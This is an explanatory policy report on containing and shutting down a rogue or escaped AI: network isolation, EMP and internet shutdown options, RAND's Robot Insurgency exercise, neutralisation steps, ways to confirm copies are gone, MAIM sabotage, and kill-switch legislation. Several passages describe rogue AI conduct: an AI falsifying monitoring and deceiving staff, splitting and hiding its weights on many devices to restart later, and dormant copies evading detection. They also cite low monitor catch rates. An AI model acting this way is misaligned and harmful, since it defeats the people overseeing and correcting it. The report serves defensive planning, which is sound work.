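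These safeguards may not fail independently, because the same capable AI could falsify the monitoring, take over the computers that would carry out a shutdown order and persuade staff that nothing was wrong.

Cutting off an agent's network access stops it only if it relies on an AI company's servers. An agent with its own weights keeps running, but it can't send copies out or receive instructions. To isolate it completely, officials would have to reach every company that provides a route in or out. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal powers for this as ill-suited, untested or both.

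### Measures with global reach

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered a much worse case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. Vermeer looked only at measures the US might conceivably take alone and at short notice, and found none of them reliable.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics by creating high voltages in wires. At its strongest, the field could reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to produce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding would cut both to a tenth. Vermeer thinks large computing centres, which would be the main targets, may be particularly well shielded. The pulse might do more harm to the power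 grid.

One weapon would produce a field above 75% of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 km². Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland US would take 50 to 100 weapons. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million km², would take about 150. The attacker would have to let the atmosphere recover between explosions, and nobody knows how long that takes.

Even if the pulses worked, they could hurt people more than the AI. People would lose much of the power and communications they needed to keep fighting it, while an AI with backups or shielded robots might recover. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

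Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it would be difficult because the internet has few central points. Networks tell each other which addresses they can reach, and if all the largest carriers withdrew these routes at once, almost the whole internet could become unreachable. Most of those carriers are probably outside the US, so the US government could not simply order them to. A capable AI might also set up other routes through smaller networks.

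The domain name system looks like an easier target. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system, and nine of the 12 have their headquarters in the US. If the root servers were shut down, most lookups would probably keep working for about a day, because other servers keep copies of the records. A shutdown would inconvenience people more than software, because a program can store numerical addresses and do without names.

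Governments could also physically disconnect the internet. There are more than 1,500 exchanges where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still carry some of it. None of these methods would remove the AI from the machines it was already on, and the people trying to remove it would have to coordinate without the internet.

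The third option is to use software to attack the AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It could use whole data centres, while its target would have to steal computing power. But it might need so much independence to succeed that people could lose control of it too, and restrictions meant to prevent that could make it too weak.

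Vermeer considers software the most promising of the three measures, though highly speculative. Police have used software to remove the Qakbot and Emotet botnets, but those botnets did not adapt during the removal. Vermeer analyzes what each measure would require, but no one has tested any of them for this purpose. They might work better than Vermeer expects against a less capable AI, but then less drastic measures would probably work too.

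### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

People choosing between these measures may not know what they are fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times in 2025 with different players each time. The players acted as senior US security officials and had two hours to decide what to recommend to the president.

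In the first half, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to recommend a response and a way to prevent further attacks. In the second half, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

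In the first half, the players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese military action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the US would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. The US could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruled out the response the US needed a week later.

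The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

The players had less confidence that the government could carry out a shutdown. They did not know which systems were most at risk, which ones to unplug first or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Many of the machines would belong to private companies, and some would come from foreign manufacturers. Some players wanted physical off switches, because an attacker who controlled a machine's software could disable a software switch. In one run, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks they needed to organise the response.

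Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI on this scale, partly because the agents in the scenario have already spread around the world. Most of the players were analysts. Only 17 of the 50 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those 17 took part in the same run. The exercise is therefore better evidence of which decisions would be difficult than of how a real government would make them.

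### Containing a system and neutralising it

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response to an escaped AI into two steps. The first, containment, stops the AI from operating freely by cutting off things it depends on, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories or power. A contained AI may still be running on an isolated machine or exist only as a stored file, so the second step, neutralisation, removes the threat itself.

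The order matters because reconnecting a network while one working copy remains restores roughly the conditions that led responders to disconnect it. If that copy and each new one could make another copy every hour, there would be more than 1,000 copies after ten hours, given enough suitable machines. The same problem occurred more slowly with Emotet, which returned within ten months of its takedown.

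Gruetzemacher describes how an AI might prepare for being disabled. It could split its weights into pieces, hide them on many people's phones and computers, and leave behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggested that the authorities were relaxing their restrictions, the program would restart the AI from the pieces. The restarted AI would run very slowly but have more information about how people had stopped it the first time. No known agent has done this, and it would require access to many devices.

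The right response also depends on whether the AI is working against the people trying to stop it. Automated systems might cause an accident by reacting to each other too quickly, as trading programs can in a stock market crash. For such accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which disconnect systems automatically and let people reset them fairly soon. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already have similar devices. If an AI is deliberately resisting, responders should use gradually more severe measures and keep each one in place until they have checked that the threat is gone.

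Those checks could take a long time while hospitals and shops need their networks back. Gruetzemacher says the surest solution is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely, or to replace the affected computers and network equipment, but doubts anyone would accept this unless the damage were close to existential. Restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" might be a workable compromise. Backup supplies of food, medicine and power would also help, because a government that can keep people safe during a shutdown is under less pressure to end it early.

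### How to tell that a system is gone

Aircrews in the 1991 Scud hunt could see burning vehicles and still wrongly claimed to have destroyed launchers. Investigators trying to confirm that an AI agent has been disabled have to rely on records, which the agent may have altered. The best evidence therefore comes from records kept on equipment the agent could not reach, such as a network company's traffic logs.

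The evidence is strongest when an AI company runs the model. Once the company's servers stop processing requests, only models that the agents installed elsewhere can still be running.

Investigators can try to account for every copy of a self-hosted agent. They could list every machine it logged into and every outgoing transfer large enough to contain its weights, then check where each transfer went. Wiping or replacing a machine removes the copy on it, but any copy on a machine missing from the list would remain.

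Investigators can roughly estimate how many copies are still missing by comparing two separate searches. Biologists count animals this way and call the method capture–recapture. Suppose one team finds 12 copies and another finds 10, and eight copies appear in both sets. The second team found eight of the first team's 12, or two-thirds, so its 10 copies are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be 15. Together the teams have found 14, so about one copy is probably still missing. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that every copy is equally easy to find, so it would not count files on unplugged drives.

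A lack of noticeable activity is also evidence that no copy survived, but its strength depends on how often a surviving copy would do something noticeable. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one copy survived, and that it would be active and do something noticeable every 30 days on average. The chance that it stays quiet for t days is exp(−t/30), or about 5% for 90 days. After 90 quiet days, the chance that a copy survived therefore falls from 50% to just under 5%.

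Waiting is much less informative if a copy might be dormant. If the original 50% consists of a 25% chance of an active copy and a 25% chance of a dormant one, 90 quiet days reduce the total only to about 34%. More waiting can't bring it below a third, because a dormant copy would be silent anyway. To reduce it further, investigators would have to make such a copy reveal itself, perhaps by lifting restrictions in one closely watched area first.

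Investigators who claim success should therefore say exactly what they have checked, for example that no agent has used a particular set of accounts since Tuesday. They usually cannot establish that the system is gone unless they know that it never had a chance to copy itself.

### Data centres that belong to another state

A government has no authority to shut down a data centre that belongs to another state. If a rogue agent is running there without the host's knowledge, the simplest solution is to tell the host, which may want it gone too. Players in every run of the RAND exercise wanted a private channel to China for this purpose. It is harder to stop a project that the other state is running deliberately.

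In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state's project to dominate others through AI would be fairly easy to sabotage. They propose a counterpart to nuclear deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that attempted such a project would expect its rivals to disable it. The rivals could begin with spying and secret sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes would probably be unnecessary.

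Large data centres are easy to damage. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon said the attack damaged buildings, interrupted their power and in some cases led to water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). The strikes shut down two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). After further strikes, Amazon expected repairs to take months (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*).

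But these were commercial sites that nobody was hiding, and Iran was already at war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM requires states to observe each other's progress towards superintelligence, and that this is harder than its supporters admit. An attacker that misjudged a project's progress could strike too late or bomb a harmless project. It could also destroy every known site but miss a more important hidden one.

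MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also argues that sabotage is unlikely to stop a rival's progress for long. Suppose a project trains a model across ten equal data centres and loses three. If it can move the work to the other seven without further losses, a ten-month run would take a little over 14 months. The weights and research notes could survive in backups. Repeated attacks would cause more delay, but each one would give the rival another reason to retaliate.

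Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage. They argue that states would therefore threaten sabotage anyway, and that it would be better to make those threats more stable. That may be a good reason to agree on rules in advance, but it doesn't make hidden projects easier to find or disable.

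Secret sabotage carries the same risk that divided the players in RAND's exercise. A state whose data centre fails may not know whether to blame a rival, criminals, an escaped AI or its own engineers. If it guesses wrong, it could attack an uninvolved country. Open strikes avoid that confusion, but the victim would know whom to retaliate against. Sabotage is therefore most plausible against a large, known site when the attacker thinks stopping the project is worth risking a war.

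### What companies and governments had prepared by late 2026

OpenAI changed its procedures after the Hugging Face attack. An AI monitor now reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Axios reports that staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This matters because in June staff saw a warning and let the test continue. OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It eventually wants to fully automate shutdowns for severe problems.

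OpenAI also temporarily slowed its research to improve its monitoring and test environments, according to The Stack, and postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

A fast shutdown rule helps only if the monitor detects the problem. Anthropic tested its monitors on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials each. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitors caught only eight attacks every time. These figures come from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its newer monitors may be better, but real attacks might be more carefully hidden than simulated ones.

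US lawmakers responded to the Hugging Face attack with a bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require leading AI companies to build a way to shut down their models (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use it in certain emergencies (Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*). In September, California's governor issued an order to advance work on a kill switch. The British government rejected calls for one the same month (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*).

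Such a law could speed up the companies' decisions but would do much less about a copy running on somebody else's machines. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) argues that it is still dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

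The technology for shutting down a known data centre is mostly available. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to controls at the level of the building, including switches that turn off its chips. They rate controls built into the chips much lower, because these don't yet have working prototypes.
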